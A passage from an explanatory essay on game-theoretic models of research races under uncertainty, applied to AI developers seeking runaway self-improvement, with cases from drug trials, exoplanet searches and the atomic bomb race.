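|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Best score in the room | −5.5 | +2.2 |

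On the combined problems, extra competitors still lowered the average score, but the best score tended to rise because with more people trying, there was a better chance that someone would find an unusually good solution. If the same holds for AI, new developers could bring the first breakthrough closer even while each developer works a little less hard.

The contests support the idea that people give up less readily when the winner is hard to predict, although the measure of uncertainty is indirect. Scores varied more on combined problems, as they should if the outcome was less certain. The top-rated competitor also won less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. Everyone in a room started level and knew when the contest would end, so the study cannot show how a programmer who was already behind would react to an unknown deadline.

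## What developers infer when no breakthrough comes

A developer may cut its effort even when no rival is ahead, because years of research have produced no breakthrough. The more research has failed, the less likely the developer should think it is that a breakthrough is possible. This is because an unbroken run of failure is certain if a breakthrough is impossible, but becomes less likely with each year of work if one is possible.

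Suppose developers begin with a belief *q*₀ that a breakthrough is possible, and that each unit of research then succeeds at a rate *λ*. If a breakthrough is possible, the chance that *Z* units of research all fail is e^(−*λZ*). If it is impossible, the chance is 1. Bayes' rule gives the belief that remains after *Z* units without success:

$$q=\frac{q_0e^{-\lambda Z}}{q_0e^{-\lambda Z}+1-q_0}$$

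Suppose two developers start out believing there is a 50% chance that a breakthrough is possible. If it is, their joint research had a 63% chance of finding one by now (*λZ* = 1). Out of 1,000 such races, the 500 where a breakthrough is impossible are all still going. Of the other 500, about 316 have ended and 184 are still going. A breakthrough is therefore possible in only 184 of the 684 races still going, so the developers' belief should have fallen from 50% to 27%.

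### How effort follows belief

*Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models a race in which firms do not know how easy the innovation is. As time passes without success, the firms grow more pessimistic, spend less on research and may leave the race.

Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, found an exact formula for a version in which a firm pays nothing merely to stay in. An effort of *u* costs *u*²/2 a year, and *n* developers compete for a prize *V*. Without discounting, each developer's effort is

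$$u=q\times\frac{2(n-1)}{2n-1}\,\lambda V$$

Everything after *q* is the effort a developer would make if it knew a breakthrough was possible. Its actual effort is that amount multiplied by *q*, its current belief that a breakthrough is possible. Extra research brings a return only if a breakthrough is possible but costs the same either way, so halving the belief halves the expected return. The cost of extra effort rises in proportion to the effort a developer already makes, so the developer halves its effort too.

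In the example, effort therefore falls by about 46% as the belief drops from 50% to 27%. Spending falls by about 71% because it depends on the square of effort.

The gradual decline depends on this cost curve. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) instead assumes that cost is proportional to investment, up to a fixed limit. When results arrive at once, investors in this model invest the maximum until their belief that a breakthrough is possible falls to a cutoff, then stop for good. If investing costs 30% of its average return when a breakthrough is known to be possible, the cutoff is 30%. Investors who began at 50% would keep investing the maximum until they had done enough research to succeed with probability 57% if a breakthrough were possible, and then quit. An outsider watching their budgets would see no sign of growing pessimism until they stopped.

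Hussain's full model also discounts research costs, but not the prize. Research therefore becomes cheaper over time relative to the prize, so effort never dies out and settles at *r*/(*nλ*), where *r* is the discount rate. If the prize were discounted at the same rate, effort would no longer level off above zero. Hussain offers cold fusion as an example of this lasting effort. After two Utah scientists announced in 1989 that they had produced fusion at room temperature, many laboratories tried to repeat the result, most failed, and research shrank to a small, persistent effort. But the researchers who persisted were those who still believed in the original experiment, so disagreement about the evidence explains the case at least as well as a model in which everyone shares one belief.

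### More rivals bring faster disappointment

In Hussain's race, adding rivals makes each developer work harder at the start, because a developer that goes slowly is then more likely to lose the prize. The first factor in the certainty effort, 2(*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), rises from 0.67 for two developers to 0.89 for five. But five developers also get through the research faster, so if they find nothing, they lose hope sooner.

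Suppose developers initially believe there is a 50% chance that a breakthrough is possible. If they knew it was possible, each would choose a hazard rate of 0.20 a year with two developers in the race, or 0.27 with five. The figures below follow from Hussain's formula without discounting. They measure effort by the hazard rate it would produce if a breakthrough were possible.

| Years without a breakthrough | Effort of each of two developers | Effort of each of five developers |
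|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.021 |

For about the first 16 months, a developer with four rivals works harder than a developer with one. After that, it works less hard. Five developers together still do more research than two, even after ten years (0.104 against 0.085). In the version with discounting, the long-run total is *r*/*λ* however many developers there are, so with more rivals, each developer ends up doing a smaller share of the same amount of research.

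Pessimism can also bring developers back, because it drives away competitors. Klein and colleagues show this for research whose results arrive late, as they do when an AI training run takes months. In an example with the same 30% cutoff and 50% belief, work already under way has a 40% chance of producing a breakthrough if one is possible. A newcomer can win only if a breakthrough is possible and all the earlier work fails. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so joining brings no gain. If the earlier work fails, the belief drops to 37.5%, but that is still above the cutoff and nobody is ahead of the newcomer, so investing is worthwhile again. Investment can therefore fall, stop and restart even though the belief only goes down.

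They illustrate this with the search for planets around other stars. When Didier Queloz began his doctorate in 1992, a decade of searching had found nothing. This lowered hopes of success, but it had also discouraged many competitors. Queloz and his supervisor, Michel Mayor, discovered the first exoplanet in 1995.

### The fair comparison

Hussain concludes that developers who doubt whether a breakthrough is possible always work less than developers who know it is. But a developer who sees a 50% chance that a breakthrough is possible also has worse prospects, on average, than one who knows it is.

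We can isolate the effect of uncertainty by comparing the doubtful developers with others who know that a breakthrough is possible but half as easy to find. On the first day, a unit of research has the same average chance of success in both cases, and Hussain's formula gives the same effort. Developers who know the rate keep up that effort throughout the race, while those in doubt reduce theirs as failures accumulate. In the two-developer example, the doubtful developers have cut their effort by 46% after about seven years. So in this model, uncertainty alone doesn't change effort at the start but dampens it later, entirely through learning.

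Developers can become less optimistic as time passes without a breakthrough, even if they are sure that one will eventually come. Suppose they think the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 a year. Five years without success make the lower rate more likely, and the average falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Their estimate falls in this way whenever the true rate is constant but they are unsure what it is.

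Pure uncertainty can also affect how many developers enter. Under Hussain's equations, with a prize of 100 and an entry fee of 10, five developers can enter profitably if a breakthrough is certain to be possible, but only three can if there is a 50% chance that it is possible. If a breakthrough is certain to be possible but half as easy to find, all five still enter, because without discounting, a delay doesn't reduce the prize's value. Discounting would narrow the gap between the last two cases, because a longer wait would make the prize less valuable.

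### When an empty search is encouraging

When earlier advances haven't reached the threshold for runaway self-improvement, developers can have more reason to expect that the next one will. Similarly, someone looking for keys that must be in one of ten rooms has more reason to expect them in the next room after finding nothing in the first five.

Suppose developers are sure that the threshold lies somewhere in the next 10 units of research, and that every point in that range is equally likely. The hazard rate, now measured per unit of research instead of per year, starts at 0.10. If they complete 5 units without reaching the threshold, it must lie in the remaining 5, and the hazard rate has doubled to 0.20. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that no threshold exists.

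| Units searched without success | Hazard rate if a threshold surely exists | Hazard rate with a 30% chance of no threshold | Belief that a threshold exists, in that second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 54% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 19% |
| Just over 10 | (already found) | 0 | 0% |

With the 30% doubt, each unit of research that brings no breakthrough makes developers less confident that runaway self-improvement is possible, but raises the chance they assign to the next unit succeeding (the hazard rate). A survey that asked them only whether runaway self-improvement was possible would record growing pessimism, even though their best course was to speed up. At 10 units, the hazard rate drops to zero.

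Whether the hazard rate *h* rises or falls depends on how developers spread their probability over the possible locations. If *f* is the density of that probability at each point, and *f*′ and *h*′ are the rates at which *f* and *h* change as research proceeds, then

$$\frac{h'}{h}=\frac{f'}{f}+h$$

The term *h* on the right is the increase that comes from having ruled out the locations already searched. The term *f*′/*f* is negative if the locations ahead are less likely than those just searched. The hazard rate therefore rises unless the density falls faster than the search eliminates possibilities. If all locations are equally likely, the density does not fall, so a 30% doubt cannot reverse the rise before the end of the search.

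### From teams to rivals

Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, proves a general result about effort in such a search, where a team must put in an unknown total amount of effort to complete a project. Past work by any member leads all of them to work harder later if the hazard rate (the chance that a little more effort completes the still-unfinished project) rises with the effort already spent, and to work less if it falls.

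Parts of Külpmann's model do not fit a race. When any team member completes the project, every member receives the full reward, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. With a constant hazard rate, each member works less as the team grows. In a race, a developer loses the prize if a rival succeeds first, which is why Hussain's developers work harder at first when there are more of them. Külpmann's team also faces a deadline, and its members work harder just before it, regardless of how the hazard rate changes. If they do not discount the future, their effort rises throughout, even when the hazard rate is falling. AI developers have no agreed deadline, but Külpmann notes that past work still has its effect without one, provided that members are impatient.

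The learning itself carries over, because an empty stretch of research changes the odds for the next stretch in the same way whoever collects the prize. Rivals do not even need to be impatient, since each has reason to hurry before the other wins. Hussain's algebra without discounting works for any hazard rate *h* per unit of joint research, and gives

$$u=\frac{2(n-1)}{2n-1}\,hV$$

Effort is proportional to the current hazard rate. In the example with a 30% chance of no threshold, each developer's effort is 1.54 times its starting level after 5 units without a breakthrough and 2.7 times after 9. At 10 units, everyone stops. Developers who knew the hazard rate was a constant 0.07 would start with the same effort and never change it. In this example, learning therefore makes pure uncertainty intensify racing until everyone stops.

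The formula requires that rivals search different ground and see one another's failures, so that all their research counts towards one total. *Duplicative search* (Matros and Smirnov, 2016) allows rivals to cover the same ground by accident. Two players look for treasure that is equally likely to be anywhere on an island. In each period, both choose how much of the unsearched area to cover, and if they find the treasure together, it is worthless to both. Searching becomes more attractive as the unsearched area shrinks, so once players start, they continue until they find the treasure or have searched the whole island.

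Suppose the island has 10 units of area, the treasure is worth 100 and searching a unit costs 4. If the players cannot coordinate, each searches 60% of the island in the first period. On average, that leaves 16% of the island unsearched, and if the treasure is still hidden, each player searches about 94% of what is left. They search a larger share because each remaining unit is more likely to hold the treasure, but competition cancels the gain from the better odds, so their expected profit is zero throughout.

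Rivals do not always search too much, however. *Shipwrecks and treasure hunters* finds that two players with intermediate patience may search less than would be efficient, because they take into account what they could still win later. (*Shipwrecks and treasure hunters* (2018) studies the same kind of island with a prize that only a lone finder collects.)

### An unknown distance to the finish

Most of these comparisons set an uncertain rate of discovery against a known one. A developer might instead know how fast it is progressing but not how far it has to go. In *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) analyse this problem for a single firm and find that a firm which discounts the future spends more at the start if the distance is uncertain than if it is known to equal its expected value.

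Suppose a firm is pursuing a prize worth 100, the discount rate is 10% a year, and progress of *u* units a year costs *u*²/2. If the firm knows that the prize is 20 units away, it starts at 2.47 units a year and accelerates as it gets closer. If the prize is equally likely to be 10 or 30 units away, the firm starts at 2.61, about 6% faster, and reaches 3.61 just before the 10-unit mark. If it finds nothing there, it knows it has 20 units to go and drops back to 2.47, a cut of nearly a third. Grossman and Shapiro call this a "disappointment effect".

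The early increase comes from discounting. If the firm knew the location, the project would be worth 60 at a distance of 10, 31 at a distance of 20 and 11 at a distance of 30. Moving the prize from 20 to 10 adds 29, while moving it from 20 to 30 removes only 20. The project is therefore worth more when the distance is uncertain than when it is known to equal the average, and the higher value justifies working faster. If the firm did not discount the future, it would work at the same steady pace whether or not it knew the location.

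Making the distance still more uncertain does not always make the project more valuable. Suppose each unit of progress costs 1 and delay does not matter. A prize of 100 is equally likely to be 10 units away or hopelessly far off. The firm pays 10 for an even chance of the prize, so the project is worth 40. Now suppose the prize has a 25% chance of being available immediately, a 25% chance of being 20 units away, and a 50% chance of being hopelessly far off. The average distance to a reachable prize is still 10, but the project is worth only 35, because the firm spends 20 rather than 10 before learning that the prize is out of reach.

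If the hazard rate never falls, the firm in Grossman and Shapiro's model raises its spending throughout and never abandons a project that was worth starting. If the rate eventually falls, the firm may cut back, and may start before the decline because it anticipates worse prospects. It quits when the hazard rate times the prize no longer covers the lowest possible cost of another unit of progress. Grossman and Shapiro left open how rivalry would affect these results.

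### Which pattern fits AI

AI developers who expect one of the next few generations of models to cross the threshold are like the person searching the last rooms. Each generation that fails to cross it makes the next seem more likely to, until they run out of generations they thought plausible. A developer closer to the sceptic Ramez Naam's view thinks it more likely that there is no threshold. If it also had no firm idea which generation might cross one, each failure would discourage it.

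Whether developers' odds rise or fall after each failure can depend on whether they measure research in tenfold increases or in fixed units. Suppose the threshold is certain to lie within the next three tenfold increases in total research, and each increase is equally likely to contain it. The first increase has a one in three chance of success. If it fails, the second has a one in two chance, and if that fails too, the third is certain to succeed. But if developers have done 1 unit of research so far, these increases take 9, 90 and 900 more units, so the average chance per unit falls from 3.7% to 0.56% and then to 0.11%. A developer whose budget grows tenfold at regular intervals therefore has better odds in each interval, while one with a fixed budget has worse odds every year. Even with a growing budget, the last increase still takes 900 units, and the prize has to be large enough to justify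 them. Naam's argument that each further advance takes exponentially more resources is therefore a reason for developers to be discouraged even if the threshold certainly exists.

The models also leave out most of what AI developers observe. They assume that research produces either a breakthrough or nothing, but actual developers see their AI systems improve and their own research speed up. This evidence can outweigh the lack of a runaway. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a runaway is possible, and that if it is, there is an 80% chance that a year would pass without one. A year without a runaway would, on its own, lower the developer's estimate to 44%. If the developer also saw its research accelerate, and thought this twice as likely if a runaway is possible as if it is not, the estimate would rise to 62%.

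On this reasoning, how much the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic should raise someone's belief in a threshold depends on what they expected to see without one. It is weak evidence for someone who expected AI to speed up research considerably and then level off, but strong evidence for someone who expected AI to make hardly any difference.

*Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) models two firms that must complete a research stage and then a development stage without knowing whether the product is viable. If each trial of a viable product succeeds 10% of the time, twenty failures in a row lower a 90% belief in viability to 52%. If each trial succeeds only 1% of the time, they lower it to 88%, because twenty failures were likely even if the product was viable. In the model, one success in the research stage proves that the product is viable. AI has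 no such milestone. Even when agents write most of a laboratory's code, this does not prove that the feedback will become strong enough to run away.

Better models also earn money whether or not a threshold exists, so pessimism about a breakthrough can reduce spending only so far. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a threshold exists at 50%, and half of its return on extra research comes from ordinary products and half from the chance of a breakthrough. If its estimate falls to 27%, its effort falls by 23%, compared with 46% if it had no product income. A laboratory with strong sales might hardly slow down even after coming to see runaway self-improvement as much less likely.

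### How people and firms react to failure

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested this kind of learning with 100 people. In each game, players could switch at any moment between a safe option that paid 10 points a second and a risky one. The risky option had an even chance of being good or bad. If it was good, it paid 2,500 points at random moments, about once every 100 seconds; if it was bad, it never paid. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average.

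In some groups, each player's risky option was good or bad independently of the others, so players could learn only from their own results. To maximise expected winnings, a player should have chosen the risky option until their belief that it was good fell to 23%, which takes about two minutes of failure, and then stopped completely. Players in pairs chose it 90% of the time while the belief was above about 36%, and 78% of the time when it was between 23% and 34%. Only two games lasted long enough for the belief to fall below 23%, and players still chose the risky option 66% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

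People grew more pessimistic, but many kept choosing the risky option long after they should have stopped. Average use of that option declined gradually, although in 83% of cases a player who left it never returned. Much of the gradual decline must therefore come from players quitting at different times. An industry could slow down smoothly in the same way while each developer either carried on or stopped.

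In other groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and players could see one another's results. Pairs then used it 59% of the time before a first success, compared with 82% when the options were independent. Part of this drop reflects faster learning, since two players who both fail gather bad news twice as fast as one. But players also took less risk at the same level of belief that the option was good. When that belief was between 23% and 34%, they used the option 51% of the time instead of 78%. Hoelzemann and Klein attribute this to free-riding, since a player could collect the safe payment while a partner found out whether the risky option worked. Exactly one player in a pair was taking the risk 63% of the time, compared with 20% when the options were independent.

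Free-riding is the part of the experiment that applies least to a race. When one player succeeded, the partner learned that the risky option was worth using, and there were still plenty of points for both. But an AI developer that waited for a rival to find the threshold might have nothing left to win. Secrecy weakens the comparison further. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) shows that players of this kind of game experiment at least as much when results are private as when everyone can see them.

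In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied real competition among drug companies, following clinical projects from 1997 to 2014 to see how companies responded when a competitor's project failed. He focused on phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. A competitor's failure could encourage other companies, because it left them more of the market, or discourage them, because it might mean that the approach did not work.

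| The failed competitor's project | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same technology | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same technology | Up 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No effect on average |

Across both kinds of same-technology failure, the exit rate rose by 23%, so the bad news about the technology outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor. A failure that removed a competitor without casting doubt on the technology encouraged companies to continue only where there was already little competition. Krieger estimates that if companies had not learned from competitors' failures, they would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, 3.7% more than they did, and that this learning redirected over two billion dollars of research spending.

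Two similar drugs may fail at about the same time because neither works, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked for this by looking at projects that were less likely to have ended anyway, and the results held. Some companies also said publicly that they stopped because a competitor had failed. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink Genetics gave that reason for stopping a trial of a similar drug. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had bought in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

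Companies in the final stage of trials reacted less to all kinds of news about competitors. Krieger attributes this to the good deal of evidence they already had about their own drug. A leading AI laboratory with years of internal results might give less weight to a rival's disappointing results for the same reason.

Krieger also found signs that companies were more willing to pursue risky projects when more competitors were using the same technology. With more competitors, a company can expect to hear of a failure sooner and stop before it has spent much. This works against the pattern in Hussain's model, where extra rivals eventually reduce each developer's effort. But it depends on companies disclosing their failures. Drug companies must register their trials and usually announce when they end a project, whereas an AI laboratory can abandon a line of research without telling anyone. An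 AI laboratory's failure to cross the threshold also doesn't happen on any particular day, so its rivals have no announcement to react to.

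## What developers infer about a hidden rival

A rival's success at a step puts it ahead and lowers every other developer's chance of winning, but it also encourages them by proving that the step is possible. Choi (1991) sums up the encouraging effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" His paper, *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, models both effects in a race in which firms must complete an intermediate stage without knowing how hard it is.

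### When a rival's success is encouraging

Suppose two developers must each complete two steps, and the first to complete both wins 100. Only the first step might be impossible. Each possible step has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, and staying in the race costs 3 a year.

If the rival completes the first step, the other developer falls behind but learns that the step is possible. Assuming equal speeds and that nobody quits, the developer that is behind has a 25% chance of winning, because it needs two successes before the rival has one more and each is equally likely to have the next success. When they were level, its chance was 50% if the first step was possible and zero if it was not. A developer that had put the chance of the step being possible at 80% therefore lowers its estimate of winning from 40% to 25%, while one that had put it at 30% raises its estimate from 15% to 25%. The rival's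 success raises the estimate of any developer that had put the chance below 50%.

The running cost of 3 a year sharpens the contrast. For a developer that was already certain the first step was possible, the rival's success cuts the value of its position from 31 to 14. A developer that had come to see only a 20% chance of that was close to quitting, because its expected return barely covered the running cost. The rival's success raises the value of its position from almost nothing to 14 and keeps it in the race, whereas a laggard that learned nothing from the leader would have had less reason to stay.

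Choi calls the firm "ambivalent", and the example of the developer that started at 80% shows why. But later papers, including Hussain's, sometimes describe his result as if the encouraging effect were always stronger.

The encouragement is weaker in AI, where no milestone short of runaway self-improvement proves that it is possible. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a threshold exists, and that a milestone, such as AI systems that do research unaided, is twice as likely if it does. If a rival reaches the milestone, the developer's estimate rises to 46%, but its chance of winning still falls from 15% to 12%. The rival's success would raise the developer's chance of winning only if the milestone were more than 3.5 times as likely with a threshold as without one.

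### What silence means

Choi assumes that firms see one another's successes. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) instead lets a firm hide its first-stage success, which changes what a rival can infer from the firm's silence.

A developer becomes pessimistic more slowly if its rival would keep a first-stage success secret. Suppose the developer begins with a 50% belief that the first stage is possible, each stage has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, and after five years the developer has not succeeded and has heard nothing from its rival. The developer's own failure alone would lower its belief to 27%. If the rival would have announced a first-stage success, its silence means that it has failed too, and the belief falls to 12%. If the rival would have kept quiet until it finished both stages, its silence means only that it has not finished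 both, and the belief falls to 21%.

In Song and Zhao's model, a firm announces an early success, hides a later one, and quits if it goes long enough without any. It hides a later success because its rival is by then close to giving up and would stay in the race if it learned of the success. Announcing would also let the rival use the solution. When the first stage is probably solvable but research is expensive, Song and Zhao find that two competing firms can be less likely to complete the project than one firm working alone, because both fear they have fallen behind and quit too soon.

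### When a rival quits

Developers may also start with private evidence about whether a breakthrough is possible. In *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010), each firm has such evidence and afterwards sees only whether its rival is still in the race. Racing here means that a firm continues when it could stop.

Suppose there is an even chance that a breakthrough is possible. Two developers, A and B, each run a private pilot study, which goes well 75% of the time if a breakthrough is possible and 25% of the time if it is not. Given its costs, A finds research worthwhile only while it thinks the chance that a breakthrough is possible is above 30%. B's costs are slightly lower, so its cutoff is 27%.

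A's pilot went well, which B can infer because A would not have started otherwise. B's pilot went badly. The two results cancel out, so B starts with a 50% estimate that a breakthrough is possible. B reaches its cutoff when their joint research would already have had a 63% chance of succeeding if a breakthrough were possible. A does not know how B's pilot went, so its estimate at that point is still 53%. If B had stayed in, A would have concluded that B's pilot had also gone well and raised its estimate to 77%. But B quits, A's estimate drops to 27%, and A quits too. If A had known B's result from the start, it would have stopped earlier.

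Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. When it occurs, the two firms together do more research than they would have if they had shared their evidence. Secrecy can also make a firm quit too early, if it underestimates how promising its rival's evidence is. An AI laboratory that sees its rivals still spending heavily may reasonably suspect that their private results are good, though the rivals may be drawing the same conclusion from the laboratory's spending.

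If firms share their evidence, those with different costs quit at different times. Moscarini and Squintani therefore treat simultaneous exits by dissimilar firms as a sign of private information. They point to the "fifth-generation" computer projects of the 1980s, in which Japanese, American, British and European teams pursued massively parallel machines and all gave up around the start of the 1990s. But the few machines the teams built sold badly, and that public failure could have led them all to quit at once without any private evidence.

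Better private evidence can be a disadvantage. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, compare an established firm with a startup that differs only in having less reliable evidence. The startup can win more often because it waits to see whether the better-informed firm quits, while the established firm relies on its own evidence and quits early if that evidence is bad. When firms cannot see each other quit, as is often true in AI, the established firm does better.

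### Not knowing whether the rival is ahead

A developer that is certain a breakthrough is possible may still not know how far its rival has progressed. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) modifies the standard two-stage race so that neither firm can see the other's progress.

As time passes, each firm thinks it more likely that its rival has finished the first stage. A firm that has not finished it grows gloomier and works less. Once it finishes, its effort jumps and then keeps rising, because it increasingly suspects that the two are level. Belief that the rival has finished the first stage never reaches certainty, because a rival that had finished long ago would probably have won by now. Without discounting, Kocourek's equations put its long-run level at 58%. With a prize of 100, they give these efforts, on the same scale as the earlier figures from Vickers:

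| The developer's own progress | Knows the rival is still in the first stage | Does not know, after a long wait | Knows the rival has finished the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in the first stage | 36 | 31 | 25 |
| Finished the first stage | 38 | 54 | 67 |

The efforts in the middle column are close to 30 and 55, the averages of the columns on either side weighted by the 58% belief. Hiding the rival's position therefore has little effect by itself on average effort in this model. But it makes a developer that is behind work harder than it would if it knew the rival's position, and a developer that is level work less hard.

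Kocourek also asks when a firm would choose to announce that it has finished the first stage. An announcement discourages a rival that is still in that stage but spurs on one that has finished it. Firms therefore announce immediately only if research is slow and costly relative to the prize, which makes the rival unlikely to catch up soon. Once one firm has announced, the other never does.

### When racing means cutting safety

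*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how knowledge of capabilities affects safety rather than spending. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Going from full precautions to none therefore raises a team's score as much as one more unit of capability. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

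Their formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams:

| Maximum capability and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *μ* = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When everyone knows both teams' capabilities, the gap between the teams determines the risk. A laggard can overtake by cutting safety, so the leader cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the danger. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader 0.1 ahead takes a 90% risk of disaster, while a leader a full unit ahead takes none. Rivals therefore take more risk if they learn that they are level and less if they learn that they are far apart.

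A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, because a strong team will probably win without doing so. The winner is therefore dangerous only if both teams are weak. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 1, there is a 25% chance that both are weak enough to take risks. When both teams' capabilities are public, there is a 44% chance that they are close enough to race dangerously. Keeping capabilities private can be riskier than making them public when enmity and the spread of capabilities are both low, as in the last row.

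Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When it is near zero, the outcome is close to a coin toss. When it is very large, the state with the higher score always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

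Luck reduces the gain from cutting safety. Under the equations for the public case, two evenly matched rivals each choose a safety level of 2 / (*m* × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster is 78% if *m* is 10 and 56% if *m* is 5. If *m* is 5 and one rival is a full unit ahead, the leader takes every precaution. The other chooses a safety level of 0.34 but wins 16% of the time, so the overall risk falls to about 10%.

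The two papers agree that states are safest when nobody knows any capability, including their own. They disagree about whether making capabilities public is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that it raises risk when enmity is high. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge raises risk only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because it reassures states with very different capabilities, and closely matched rivals gain less by cutting safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect research to be less decisive in its early stages, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off.

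In both models, developers are uncertain about capabilities, not about the threshold for runaway self-improvement. An unknown threshold that was the same for both rivals would not affect the results, because only the difference between their scores matters. Armstrong and colleagues compare their no-information case to AI research, where they say teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. But that difficulty would be largely the same for all teams, whereas the model draws each team's capability separately.

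Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with two Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted of a large missile force that it did not have. American officials believed the United States was behind and built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. The paper classes this as a race with private capabilities and a large perceived gap. The space race, which the United States joined in earnest after the Soviet satellite Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957, is its example of public capabilities and a small gap. But the two cases are hard to separate, because the rocket that launched Sputnik was a modified Soviet intercontinental missile.

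### The atomic bomb

The wartime effort to build an atomic bomb is the race that most resembles a hunt for a hidden threshold. At first, nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite estimates from 1939 and 1940 that ranged from 44 tons of uranium-235 to one pound. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the government, reported that about 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. This was the kind of encouraging news Choi describes, although it came from a friendly team. It helped persuade American officials to begin a full-scale effort, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was taking 0.4% of American national income.

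American spending thus rose as uncertainty about the bomb fell, but lower uncertainty may not have caused the increase. The new estimates also made the bomb look much closer than the pessimistic ones had, and the United States entered the war in December 1941, which would have raised military spending anyway.

Fear of a German bomb was nevertheless a strong motive. Walker's history of the German project, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, traces the start of the Manhattan Project to credible reports of German work. According to OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a US Department of Energy history, the project's leaders believed for most of the war that they were in a race, and only an intelligence mission to Europe near the war's end could confirm that they were not. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* says that by the end of 1942 the Germans had already judged a bomb project unlikely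 to succeed. The Americans therefore spent about two years racing a rival that had, in effect, dropped out. Seeing Germany drop out could have changed their beliefs, as a rival's visible exit does in Moscarini and Squintani's model, but they had no view of the German decision when it was made.

Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter had alerted President Roosevelt to the danger, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. His regret suggests that better intelligence might have prevented the race from starting, though it might not have stopped one already under way. In November 1944 the Alsos intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress the Germans had made, and the Manhattan Project carried on. Only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left over Germany's lack of progress. By then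 the project had built its factories, and the United States was still fighting Japan, so the end of the German threat removed only one of its reasons to continue.

### Germany's decision in 1942

Germany faced the same uncertainty about the physics and made the opposite choice. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, consulted the country's nuclear physicists in his search for new weapons. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* reports that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the project, was sceptical, and that Germany then gave up the idea of a bomb. According to the Deutsches Museum, a science museum in Munich, Heisenberg did not promise a weapon in time to affect the war, but he successfully argued for continued research because the Americans were probably working on the same thing. The possibility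 of a rival kept German research going without persuading the government to start an industrial programme.

Germany more likely gave up because it judged that a bomb was too far away than because it believed a rival was ahead. The two programmes had achieved similar results until that summer, according to the museum, and the German scientists did not think they were losing. In August 1945 the British secretly recorded ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house in England. The transcripts show that Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the Hiroshima bomb was atomic.

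Historians have disagreed about how well the German scientists understood the problem. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, thought they had misunderstood basic features of a bomb. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that the German project was a real weapons programme and that its team knew what it was doing. If Goudsmit was right, a technical error may explain the German decision, which would then be weak evidence of how a well-informed developer responds to uncertainty.

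Resources also differed greatly. The German army wanted weapons it could use soon, and bombing later made research difficult or impossible. The United States could afford a huge project that might fail. Another gap in the evidence is what Germany knew about the American project. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on the question and warned that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that it knew nothing. Without knowing what German leaders believed about the Americans, we cannot tell how they would have responded to clear evidence of a race.

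### The hydrogen bomb

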